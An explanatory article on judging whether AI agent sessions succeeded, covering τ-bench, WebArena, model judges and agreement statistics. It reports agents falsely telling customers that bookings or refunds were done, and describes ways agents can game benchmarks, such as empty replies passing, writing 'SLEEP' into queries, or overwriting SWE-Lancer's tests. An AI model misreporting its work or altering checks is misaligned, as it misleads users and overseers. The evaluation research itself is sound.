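# How to judge whether a multi-turn agent session succeeded: fixed rules, model-scored rubrics and goal-based judgement

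## What does it mean for an agent session to succeed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can call tools, which are functions that search a database, change a record, send a message or run code. Companies use agents for customer service, office work and programming, often through conversation. For example, a customer asks for something, and the agent asks a question back, looks something up, makes a change and reports what it did. A *session* is one complete run, from the first user message to the end. Developers judge whether sessions succeeded so that they can compare models, find faults before a release and monitor agents that already serve customers. The main score of an agent benchmark is often the share of sessions that passed.

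An *evaluator* is whatever produces a verdict on a finished session. It may be a fixed rule (a check coded in advance), a model judge (a language model instructed to score the session) or a person. All three make mistakes, and counting those mistakes requires first deciding what a correct verdict would be.

### The parts of a session

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a small simulated airline. The airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, tools for reading and changing that database, and a written policy on matters such as baggage and refunds. A second language model, the *simulated user*, plays the customer. It works from a note, hidden from the agent, that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent can access the database only through its tools, and the simulated user sees the agent's messages but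 not its tool calls.

In one example, a customer asks to change a basic-economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. Success therefore can't be defined only as doing what the opening message asked.

When a session ends, an evaluator has two things to work with. The *transcript* is the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The *end state* is the condition of the database, files or website afterwards. Terminology varies. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls a session a "trial", an evaluator a "grader" and the end state the "outcome".

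### Why an average over turns is not enough

Averaging the scores of an agent's replies can rank a failed session above a successful one, because every reply gets the same weight even though a single tool call can decide the outcome. Suppose each good reply scores 1 and each poor reply scores 0. In one session, the agent gives nine accurate, polite replies, but then the booking tool returns an error and the tenth reply tells the customer that everything is in order. The mean is 0.9, and the customer has no flight. In another ten-reply session, the agent misunderstands the date, apologises, asks a needless question and then books the right seat. The three poor replies lower the mean to 0.7, but the customer can travel.

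Longer sessions are more likely to contain a wrong reply. If each reply independently has a 95% chance of being right, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of ten-reply sessions contain no wrong reply. Real conversations show a similar but milder drop. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that Amazon employees use for questions about leave, expenses and office software. They divided each conversation into the user's separate goals and counted a goal as met only if every turn devoted to it was right. The assistant met 78% of all goals, but 66% of those that took two or more turns.

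Under Piskala and colleagues' rule, a session fails if any reply was bad, even if the user rephrases the question and then gets the correct answer. The figure therefore measures smoothness as well as achievement. They mention two alternatives, giving partial credit for the good turns or judging the final turn alone. Sessions that contain several requests raise a similar question. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark in which the user follows an opening query with further ones, scores a dialogue by the fraction of its queries that the agent fully resolved. An agent that resolves two out of three scores 0.67, though that result may be useless to a traveller who needed the flight, the hotel and the transfer between them.

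Per-turn scores are still useful because they help a developer find where a conversation went wrong. For this reason, Rawat, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report scores at both levels in *Pre-Act*. They match each action against a recorded correct one, then run whole conversations to see whether the agent completes the task. They add that most public datasets consist of "happy path" conversations, in which users supply correct and straightforward information, so turn-by-turn scores on such data are weak evidence of how an agent copes when a user goes off topic or gets a detail wrong.

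### "Your flight has been booked"

Anthropic illustrates the difference between transcript and end state with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

The gap is common. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 sessions from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with agents from eight model families. For example, an airline agent reports that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database records neither. Such false claims of completion ended 45% of the 393 failed airline sessions and 47% of the 895 failed retail sessions. Advani classified the closing messages by searching for tell-tale phrases. A hand check of 200 messages agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases, so the shares are approximate but hardly an artefact of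 the method. Among 442 failed telecom sessions, the share was only 3%. The simulated user in that domain can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims, but Advani calls this a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one domain of that type.

The end state can also mislead an evaluator who checks the wrong part of it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through an airline booking without taking the page snapshots that would have shown whether the clicks worked, but announced success anyway. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking process was complete. An evaluator who looked only at the calendar would have found two flights, but would have needed the airline's records to tell whether they were booked.

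Besides the end state, an evaluator can examine what the agent told the user and the path it took, meaning the order of its questions, lookups and changes. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right. One τ-bench customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much money each of two options would save. An agent that files the return but never states the savings has updated the database correctly but hasn't answered the customer's question. An agent could also file the correct return without first asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy requires. Yao and colleagues point out that their scoring, which checks the final database and the information given to the user, would pass that session. Answering a plain question about baggage rules doesn't change the database, so success depends almost entirely on what the agent tells the user.

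### What the evaluator checks, and who does the checking

An agent evaluation can be both rule-based and goal-based, though discussions often treat the two as alternatives. "Rule-based" means that code does the checking, rather than a model or a person. "Goal-based" means checking whether the user's goal was achieved, whatever wording or route the agent used, rather than whether the agent produced a particular form of words. In the flight session, code, a model or a person could check either the goal or the wording.

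| Check | Who checks | What they check | Fixed rule? | Goal-based? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the last message for the words "Your flight has been booked" | Code | Wording | Yes | No |
| Compare the reservations in the database with the expected ones | Code | Goal | Yes | Yes |
| Ask a model whether the last message has the same wording as a reference answer | Model | Wording | No | No |
| Ask a model whether the customer now holds the flight they wanted | Model | Goal | No | Yes |

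The database comparison always gives the same verdict on the same input, regardless of how the agent phrased anything or which flights it looked up. It is goal-based to the extent that the task's author recorded the right end state. The model that compares wording has the drawbacks of both approaches, since its verdict may change between runs and it may still reject a good paraphrase.

Anthropic lists brittleness to valid variations as a weakness of code-based graders in general, and its table puts both string matching and outcome checks in that group. Most of that brittleness comes from matching words, so a team with this problem can often keep the code and change what it checks. Switching to a model that still compares against a reference sentence would help little. The evaluator in *ToolTurns* combines code and a model, first running a fixed rule to reject failures that code can identify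 with certainty and little compute, then calling a model judge on the rest. A rubric, a written list of criteria that a model scores one by one, can likewise mix items about wording with items about the goal.

Early evaluations of spoken dialogue systems compared replies with a key of reference answers. Walker, Litman and colleagues objected in *PARADISE* (1997) that such a key is tied to one way of conducting the conversation. They listed only the facts that the user and system had to exchange (from Torino, to Milano, in the evening, at 8 p.m.), so a dialogue of 23 utterances and one of 10 could count as equally successful. They counted a dialogue's length and repairs against it separately. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people playing tourists and clerks, used two rates. *Inform* is the share of dialogues in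 which the system offered a suitable place or train, and *Success* is the share in which it also supplied every detail requested. Research groups computed both rates with code, but their scripts differed. Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored 13 systems in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) and found that these differences made the published figures incomparable. Systems also had to reply within conversations that other people had already held. According to *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022), one system scored 85.4% for success that way and 91.0% when it talked to a simulated user. *MAC* (2025) kept MultiWOZ's goals, required that every constraint be met, and used a model to check the results.

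### Counting an evaluator's errors

Suppose an airline collects 100 sessions (the numbers are invented). Experts review each one using the transcript and the database, and conclude that 60 succeeded and 40 failed. A model judge then scores the same sessions from the transcripts alone.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks as success | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Judge marks as failure | 6 | 28 | 34 |
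| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 12 failed sessions that the judge marked as successful are *false passes*, and the 6 successful sessions that it marked as failed are *false fails*. *Precision* is the share of sessions marked successful that actually succeeded (54 / 66, or 82%). *Recall* is the share of successful sessions that the judge marked successful (54 / 60, or 90%). False passes lower precision and false fails lower recall, so the two measures together show which error an evaluator makes more often, which accuracy alone can't show. This judge tends to be lenient, and would report a success rate of 66% when the true rate is 60%.

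Some authors count failures, rather than successes, as the positive cases. Advani, for example, tests a detector that flags suspected false claims of completion. When it flags a tenth of all sessions, its precision is 50%, so half of the flagged sessions are false alarms.

Judge and experts agree on 54 + 28 = 82 sessions out of 100. Some of that agreement would arise even if the judge had handed out its 66 passes at random, and *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts it. With *p* for the observed agreement and *pₑ* for the agreement expected by chance,

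κ = (*p* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

By chance, both would say "success" in 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.396 of sessions and "failure" in 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136, so *pₑ* = 0.532. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.288 / 0.468, or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "good". The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* reproduces this scale with the warning that it is only a guide.

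If the agent improves so that 90 of the next 100 sessions succeed, the same judge still passes 90% of good sessions (81 of 90) and 30% of bad ones (3 of 10). Its agreement with the experts rises to 88 of 100 (81 + 7). Chance agreement rises faster, to 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.772, so kappa falls to 0.108 / 0.228, or 0.47. A line of code that marks every session as successful would agree with the experts 90 times out of 100 and have 100% recall, beating the model judge on both measures. But its chance agreement would also be 0.90, so its kappa would be 0.

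Statisticians have long known about this effect but disagree about whether kappa is at fault. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare tables of 100 cases in which two raters agree 85 times. Kappa is 0.70 when the two categories are about equally common (40 joint "yes" and 45 joint "no") and 0.32 when one is rare (80 joint "yes" and 5 joint "no"). They regard this as a defect of kappa and recommend a different statistic, which is 0.82 for the second table. For agent sessions, however, the low kappa is informative. In the second table at least one rater said "no" in 20 cases, and both did in only 5 of them. If "no" means a failed session, the raters mostly disagree about which sessions failed, and finding those is usually the purpose of the evaluation. Kappa still has a weakness, because its value depends on how many sessions succeed. The 0.62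 and the 0.47 above belong to the same judge with the same error rates, but readers can discover this only if the evaluation publishes all four counts.

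## How do fixed rules check a finished session?

Fixed rules that check the agent's words or the end state differ in how much has to match. The strictest accept only a reply that matches the reference answer character for character. The loosest pass any session in which a single fact is true, such as the phone having a signal.

### Rules that match words

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets agents 812 tasks on working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing platform and a store's management pages. The agent gets one instruction and then works alone, so a session is not a conversation. The benchmark's checks on written answers are still a useful introduction because they range from very strict to fairly loose.

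The strictest fixed rule is a whole-string match, which WebArena calls `exact_match`. In one task, the agent must find the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference answer is "Samantha Jones". An agent that replies "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails because of the extra words. WebArena uses this rule mainly where answers have a standard format.

The `must_include` rule is less strict and passes an answer if the reference text appears anywhere in it. Another task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a given phone number. The code searches the answer separately for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", so the agent may put them in either order and in any sentence.

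With a pattern match, the programmer writes a regular expression, which describes a set of strings. Suppose the correct walking time between two places is 2 hours and 58 minutes. The pattern `2\s*(h|hours?|:)\s*58` accepts "2h58min", "2 hours 58 minutes" and "2:58". It rejects "178 minutes", which is also correct, unless the programmer anticipates that format. The pattern also can't check whether the agent gave the time for walking rather than driving. WebArena has a task of this kind, and Zhou and colleagues score it with a model instead of a fixed rule. Their third function, `fuzzy_match`, uses GPT-4 to check whether the answer means the same as the reference, although the benchmark otherwise relies on code.

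Some WebArena tasks are impossible on purpose. One asks for the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't provide. The reference answer is "N/A", and the agent passes only if it gives an equivalent response instead of making up a number.

### How τ-bench scores a session

Yao and colleagues multiply the results of τ-bench's two checks, one of the final database and one of the information given to the user:

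reward = *r*_action × *r*_output

The first factor, *r*_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to a reference database, and 0 otherwise. The second, *r*_output, is 1 if every string on the task's list of required information appears in the agent's messages to the user, and 0 otherwise. The reward is their product, so it is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

The τ-bench customer who wants to return the water bottle also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She can't do both, because the shop's policy allows returns and exchanges only for orders with the status "delivered", and either transaction changes that status. Her instructions are to find out how much each option saves and choose the larger saving. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. In a correct session, the agent returns the bottle without exchanging the other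 items, and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

The evaluator builds the reference database by starting with a fresh copy of the original and replaying the correct action the task's author recorded, in this case a single return request. It then compares the result with the database the agent left behind.

| What happens in the session | *r*_action | *r*_output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order once and gives both figures in one message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
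| The agent looks up the order three times and gives the figures in separate messages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent files the return without waiting for the customer's "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent sends the refund to a different payment method | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent gives both figures and announces the return, but never files it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent files the return but writes "about $42" instead of "$41.64" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

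The agent can make any number of lookups without affecting the result, because lookups don't change the database. The order, length and tone of the conversation don't affect the result either, nor does the wording around the two figures. But an otherwise perfect session fails if the agent rounds one of those figures, because "41.64" is not a substring of "about $42".

τ-bench leaves other breaches of policy unchecked besides the missing confirmation in the third row. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), an agent in a retail session made all three requested changes correctly, and the session passed the database rule. A model judge rejected the session because the agent repeatedly sent a message and a tool call in the same turn, which the policy prohibits.

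Comparing the whole database also catches any change that isn't in the reference. If the agent returns the bottle but also overwrites the customer's address, the two databases differ and the session fails. The task's author therefore doesn't have to list the damage an agent might do.

### Why the user's instructions must allow only one outcome

This strictness is fair only if the task has a single correct end state, but databases record many details that a customer may not care about. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, describe tasks in which the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't say which one to use. The agent can match the card in the reference only by chance. In a retail cancellation task, the instructions didn't settle which of the shop's two accepted reasons applied, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake".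 Yano and colleagues repaired such tasks by adding the missing detail.

This is why instructions for simulated users are so specific. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an airline task in which a customer wants to book the same flight she took on May 10. She wants economy, has no bags, declines insurance and will pay only with one of her certificates. She would like to bring a second passenger, but will travel alone if the total exceeds $500. A real customer might leave half of this open, but here each sentence removes a choice that could otherwise lead to a second acceptable reservation. The $500 condition ensures that the simulated user has an instruction to follow whatever the price.

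Task writers can't easily find every ambiguity by rereading their own instructions, so they run the task. Yao and colleagues had an agent attempt each draft task, then read the transcript and reworded any instructions that allowed more than one result. They also ran the finished retail tasks many times and examined those with low success rates. For τ²-bench, reviewers could correct a transient error by the agent or the simulated user during a test run, so that the task ran to the end. They then looked for instructions that were too vague, too restrictive or compatible with several outcomes. Yano and colleagues ran each airline and retail task three times with one capable model and inspected those it failed at least twice.

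If a capable agent repeatedly fails a task, the reference may be wrong. If results change from run to run, the task may leave a choice unspecified. Neither sign appears if the test agent happens to make the same choice as the task's author every time. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some invalid tasks because they relied on one model. They found that about a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, even after the earlier checks.

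### Assertion functions in τ²-bench

A task's author can test only the facts that matter instead of requiring one complete end state. Barres and colleagues did this in the telecom part of τ²-bench, where a customer reports a fault and the agent has to guide them through the repair. The simulated customer has its own tools to check a simulated phone's status bar, switch airplane mode on or off, and take out the SIM card and put it back.

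Each small fault comes with three types of function. An *initialisation function* creates the problem, for example `set_airplane_mode(True)`. A *solution function* is a tool call that fixes it, here `toggle_airplane_mode()`. An *assertion function* tests the end state, such as `assert_service_status("connected")`, which checks that the phone has service.

Barres and colleagues combine two faults in one of their published examples. Before the conversation starts, code switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The customer, John Smith, complains that his phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The agent asks him to turn off airplane mode, which he does, but the phone still has no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells him to take it out and reinsert it. After he does, the status bar shows full signal. When the session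 ends, the evaluator calls the assertion function, finds that the phone is connected and passes the session.

An agent that started with the SIM card would also pass, as would one that asked several needless questions. An agent that stopped after airplane mode would fail. The assertion checks only the phone's service, so the session would still pass if the agent had also persuaded the customer to turn off data roaming for no reason. A comparison with a complete reference state would have caught that change. Assertion functions therefore accept more than one good ending, but their author must think of every fact worth protecting.

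Because the faults are small pieces of code, a program can combine them into larger tasks and check the result. It selects at most one fault from each of 15 groups, runs all the initialisation functions, and then applies the solutions. It keeps the task only if the assertions hold at the end and the problem remains unsolved until every solution function has run. This shows that the task has a solution and that every step in it is necessary. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 telecom tasks this way and selected 114 for the benchmark. Yano and colleagues saw no need to recheck that set by hand, because the way it was built guarantees that each task can be solved.

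τ²-bench also lets each task choose its criteria from five types.

| Criterion | What it checks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | The final database matches the reference | Code |
| Status assertion | Particular facts about the end state | Code |
| Communicated information | The agent told the user what the task requires | Code |
| Action matching | Each recorded solution call occurs in the transcript | Code |
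| Natural-language assertion | A described event, such as the agent diagnosing the cause | Model |

The telecom tasks use status assertions alone. For other tasks, the choice of checks can matter a good deal. The documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, shows a task record from its *tau2 bench* with no required actions and no required information. The only listed criterion is "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation." A database check can confirm that the agent cancelled nothing, but it can't distinguish an agent that explained the refusal from one that never responded to the request. To score that difference, a model has to read the transcript.

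Users of the benchmark differ on which tasks include a model's judgement in the score. *The Default Trap* (2026), which followed the benchmark's own specification, included model-judged assertions in the scores of 5 of its 15 retail tasks and none of its airline tasks. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version in the UK AI Security Institute's collection of ready-to-run evaluations, describes airline scoring as a check of tool calls plus a grading model that decides whether the agent met certain goals. Two published "τ²-bench airline" scores may therefore come from different scoring methods. The effect may be small. Inspect Evals reports 58% for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, against 62.5% on the benchmark's leaderboard, a difference smaller than the standard error of 7 points. But with only 50 tasks, a real difference of that size would be hard to detect.

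### Checks on web addresses and page content

WebArena had used checks similar to assertions for tasks that involve finding or changing a page. The simplest one checks the URL where the agent finished. If the instruction is to open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, the code compares that URL with the address of the filtered list. The result is the same whether the agent clicked through menus or typed the address directly.

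For tasks that change a site, Zhou and colleagues first write a *locator*, code that retrieves the relevant content. It can query the site's database, call one of the site's programming interfaces or select an element on a page. The evaluator then applies the word rules described above to whatever the locator returns. One instruction is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The locator finds the address of the latest post, and the code checks that it contains "/f/nyc", the New York forum. It then extracts the text of the post and searches it for "a car in NYC". Any post that meets both conditions passes, regardless of the agent's closing message.

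The same `must_include` function can check what the agent told the user, when applied to its answer, or what the agent did, when applied to a page. The check covers only the content that the locator retrieves. If the agent had published another post by mistake before the correct one, this code would not find it.

### What fixed rules save, and what they cost to build

Most of the cost of testing an agent comes from running the conversation. With GPT-4.1 playing both sides, Barres and colleagues paid about 9 cents per task for the agent and 6 cents for the simulated user, or roughly $40 to run every task in τ²-bench once. Comparing two databases or calling an assertion function afterwards takes almost no time and adds no model fees, so a team can re-score all its saved sessions whenever it corrects a rule. *The Default Trap* computed its retail and airline checks from saved end states and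 transcripts, and used 84 sessions to cross-check the database scores.

Fixed rules give the same session the same score every time, which makes comparisons between agents easier to interpret. An agent's scores still vary between runs, sometimes widely. One small model in J-tau averaged 33.6% on the telecom tasks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Because the telecom evaluator is deterministic, this variation comes from the conversations, in which both the agent and the simulated user may behave differently each time. A model judge would add its own variation, and the developer would have to separate it from the variation in the conversations.

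Fixed rules also make failures easier to trace. If "41.64" is missing, the developer knows which figure the agent failed to give. A failed assertion shows which condition doesn't hold, and a comparison of two databases can show which records differ. The developer still has to work out why the agent went wrong, but knows where in the transcript to start reading.

Before fixed rules can check a session, someone has to do the larger job of building an environment that code can inspect and reset. In AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, agents write code to operate simulated versions of nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which used the benchmark, 1,780 unit tests cover 98% of the engine that runs these applications. Unit tests are small programs that check whether other code works. The engine needs them because if the payment application credited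 the wrong account, every verdict that depended on its records would be unreliable. Each of the 750 tasks also needs several assertions written by hand.

Language models now do part of this work. For τ²-bench, they drafted the database structure, the tools and the unit tests, and people corrected the code until every test passed. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) automates more of the construction by having one model write each task and its checking program and another review them. An accepted task needs 2.67 rounds of repair on average, costs about $35 to $40 and takes one to two hours to build. A set of 100 tasks would cost around $4,000, which is modest compared with AppWorld's handwritten assertions, but people still review each task for realism, clarity and a correct reference.

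Changing the environment causes further problems because the rules depend on exact values. Yano and colleagues compared J-tau with a version of the benchmark they had translated only by machine. In the translated version, customers' names were in English in the database but in Japanese script in the conversation, so lookups failed. Many tools also still expected English values, although their descriptions were now in Japanese. For one strong agent, a model that classified the failures attributed 54 of 342 retail sessions to faults in the evaluation framework in the translated version, but only 4 in J-tau. To reduce these failures, Yano and colleagues had to change the database, tools and instructions together.

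Fixed rules also require someone to know the right end state in advance. A benchmark's author knows it because they wrote both the customer's wishes and the initial database. A company reviewing past conversations with real customers has the records but no reference database to compare them with. It can still apply general assertions, such as that no refund exceeds the price paid, but these rule out only certain errors.

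### The versions in use today

The designs described here mostly come from WebArena (2023), τ-bench (2024) and AppWorld (2024), but a team starting now should use later versions. The original τ-bench repository is marked as outdated, and its maintainers released the current version, τ³-bench, in March 2026, according to the article *Τ bench* on Systems Analysis. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says τ³-bench corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in the airline, retail and telecom sets, many of them found by outside auditors. For WebArena, *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a later release with deterministic evaluators and audited tasks and reference answers.

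τ³-bench adds a banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Sierra's evaluator examines whether the agent made the correct updates, such as opening a dispute, freezing a card or issuing a credit, and disregards how convincing the conversation sounds. Inspect Evals gives more detail: most banking tasks compare the final database with one produced by replaying the required actions, and the rest check that the agent performed those actions.

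While adapting this domain, the Inspect Evals developers found that the original code had no table for reports of discrepancies in interest payments, so the database silently failed to store any that an agent filed. The same code produced the reference database, which lacked the reports too. As a result, the fault didn't make correct sessions fail, but a database comparison alone could not show whether an agent had filed such a report.

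*τ^τ-bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, applies τ-bench's basic rule to a much harder task. A coding agent must build a complete customer-service agent from a company's documents, and the result is then tested on simulated customers. A session passes when the final database and the information given to the user match the recorded outcome, whatever tools or architecture the coding agent chose. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of sessions, compared with 82.2% for a reference agent written by experts. Where a task also sets expectations for how the agent phrases its messages, model judges assess the phrasing using rubrics.

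## When do fixed rules give the wrong verdict?

A fixed rule can pass a session in which the agent failed or reject one in which it succeeded, and it will repeat the mistake every time it checks that session. A wrong reference answer can cause both errors in the same task, and the remedy is to correct the task's data rather than the checking code.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, surveyed 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers use, wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from what they learned, and applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Under the checklist, a benchmark has *task validity* when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. It has *outcome validity* when a positive result from the evaluator means that the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks lacked task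 validity, seven lacked outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

### Passing by doing nothing

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, explains the refusal and changes nothing. An agent that returns an empty reply also changes nothing, so the final database matches the reference and *r*_action is 1. These tasks don't require any particular strings in the reply, so *r*_output is also 1 and the empty reply earns the full reward.

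Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. The gap between the two widens under pass^k, which measures reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. An ordinary agent's pass^k falls as *k* grows because its behaviour varies between attempts, but the do-nothing agent's stays at 38%.

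They also tried an agent that outputs all the data, which scored 40% and 9.6%. It passes the same tasks as the empty agent, plus a few whose required text is short or appears word for word in the database. If the only required string is "4", almost any long output will contain it. The gain is small because most of the other tasks require changing the database, which printing records doesn't do.

Zhu and colleagues describe these results as overestimates of 38% and 40%, but subtracting either figure from every published score would be a mistake, because a capable agent that refuses a forbidden refund and explains why deserves to pass. The figures are better read as a floor, the part of the score that requires no ability. A session that crashed before the agent's first reply would presumably pass these tasks too. The floor matters most when a team compares weak agents or trains an agent to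 maximise the score.

A developer can discover the problem in minutes by running an empty agent before publishing the benchmark. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, included a result for a trivial baseline, a search engine. A coded rule could also fix part of the problem by requiring at least one lookup of the booking and one message to the customer, but it would still pass an agent that looked up the booking and then talked about something else.

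### Rules that look for a sign of success

A reply can contain a required string without giving the right information. For example, "You would not save $54.04" would pass a check for "54.04". τ-bench loses marks on the checklist because it has no way to handle such negations.

The same weakness appears when code searches a log instead of a message. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in websites. One attack is to insert a `SLEEP` command into a database query and infer the database's contents from the delay. The benchmark's rule searched the database log for the word `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%.

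Code tests can also check too few cases. In one task from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, the agent must repair a plotting library that fails when data are missing. The test covers only rows missing both the *x* and *y* values. One agent's patch deletes missing values from each column separately and reports an error if the columns then differ in length. The patch passes the test, but a user with a gap in only one column would still get an error. SWE-Lancer had a different fault, which let agents overwrite its test files. An agent that replaced the tests with a statement that is always true would score 100% without completing any task.

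Zhu and colleagues report that WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, but this figure is harder to interpret. In their introduction, they attribute the 5.2% to string matching, but in their detailed findings they also attribute it to the model judge that WebArena uses for some answers. In their example, the judge made the error. An agent was asked how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the judge accepted it. A fixed rule that searched for "63" would have rejected the answer.

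WebArena's substring rule ignores everything in the answer except the expected text, so an agent that lists every customer in the shop passes because the list includes the right one. The published range doesn't show how much of the overestimate comes from this rule and how much from the judge, so it is weak evidence against fixed rules in particular.

### Correct work that fails

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a published scientific paper and must reproduce particular results. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to corrected grading and a less constrained *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Kapoor (2025), whose team maintains the benchmark as part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), separates the effects of these two changes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using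 Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Scaffold | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the team's own | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Eight tasks regraded by hand, one removed | 95% |

The new scaffold accounts for 36 points of the 53-point jump from 42% to 95%, and the grading accounts for the other 17. Attributing the whole jump to bad rules therefore overstates their effect by a factor of three. The scaffold's effect also depends on the model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent.

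The numerical rule failed in an instructive way. To allow for random variation, the maintainers ran each task three times themselves and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. Under the usual formula, the interval is

*x̄* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *x̄* is the mean of the runs, *s* their standard deviation, *n* their number and *t* a constant that is about 4.30 for three runs. Suppose the runs gave 96.0, 96.1 and 96.3. The interval would extend from about 95.4 to 96.9, and an answer of 96.12 would pass easily. But if the paper's code is fully deterministic, all three runs give the same number, *s* is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point. Anthropic's example is an answer of "96.12" that the grader rejected because it expected "96.124991…". The rule was strictest for the papers that were easiest to reproduce.

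Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading, or allowed a correct method the maintainers hadn't anticipated. The task the maintainers removed depended on a dataset whose web address no longer worked.

These faults went unnoticed for so long because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark appeared, so they rarely produced correct answers for the rules to reject. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was adequate for about the first 80% of the benchmark, but that a person had to check the remaining failures.

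Checking only failures can raise a score but never lower it, because the review misses any wrong answers that the original rules passed. The leaderboard also mixes two standards. *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a manually validated score, 95.5%, only for Opus 4.5, while the next agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, has 62.2% under the original grading. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% under that same grading.

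False fails can also favour one model over another. Anthropic describes several faulty tasks in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The instructions were to optimise until reaching a stated score, but the grading code required a higher one. An agent could therefore pass if it ignored the stated score and kept optimising, but failed if it stopped there as instructed. According to Anthropic, this penalised Claude for following the instructions. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, but the grading error would affect any model that stopped at the stated score.

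Terminal-Bench sets agents technical tasks on the command line. Auditors found that some of its tests required a script to be in a particular location. If the instructions didn't name that location, an agent could write a working script and fail for saving it elsewhere. A good solution can also fail if it relies on a policy loophole. In a τ²-bench flight task, Opus 4.5 found the customer a better solution this way but failed the test as written.

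Rules can also become wrong after they are written. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software, and some of its checks look for named elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. They estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

### Wrong reference answers

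The most thorough account of errors in τ-bench's reference answers is *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from a research team at Amazon. The team reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and listed corrections to the recorded actions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 retail tasks.

| What the customer wants | Recorded as correct | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Complains about a delay but keeps the flight | Send a $150 certificate | Look up the booking and send nothing |
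| Exchange an item for the cheapest version | Exchange it for the identical item | Exchange it for the cheapest version |
| Pay with the gift card that has the smallest balance | Charge a different gift card | Charge the one with the smallest balance |
| Book a flight, with no stated number of free bags | No bags | No bags or three bags |
| Cancel an order, for either of two accepted reasons | "No longer needed" only | Either reason |

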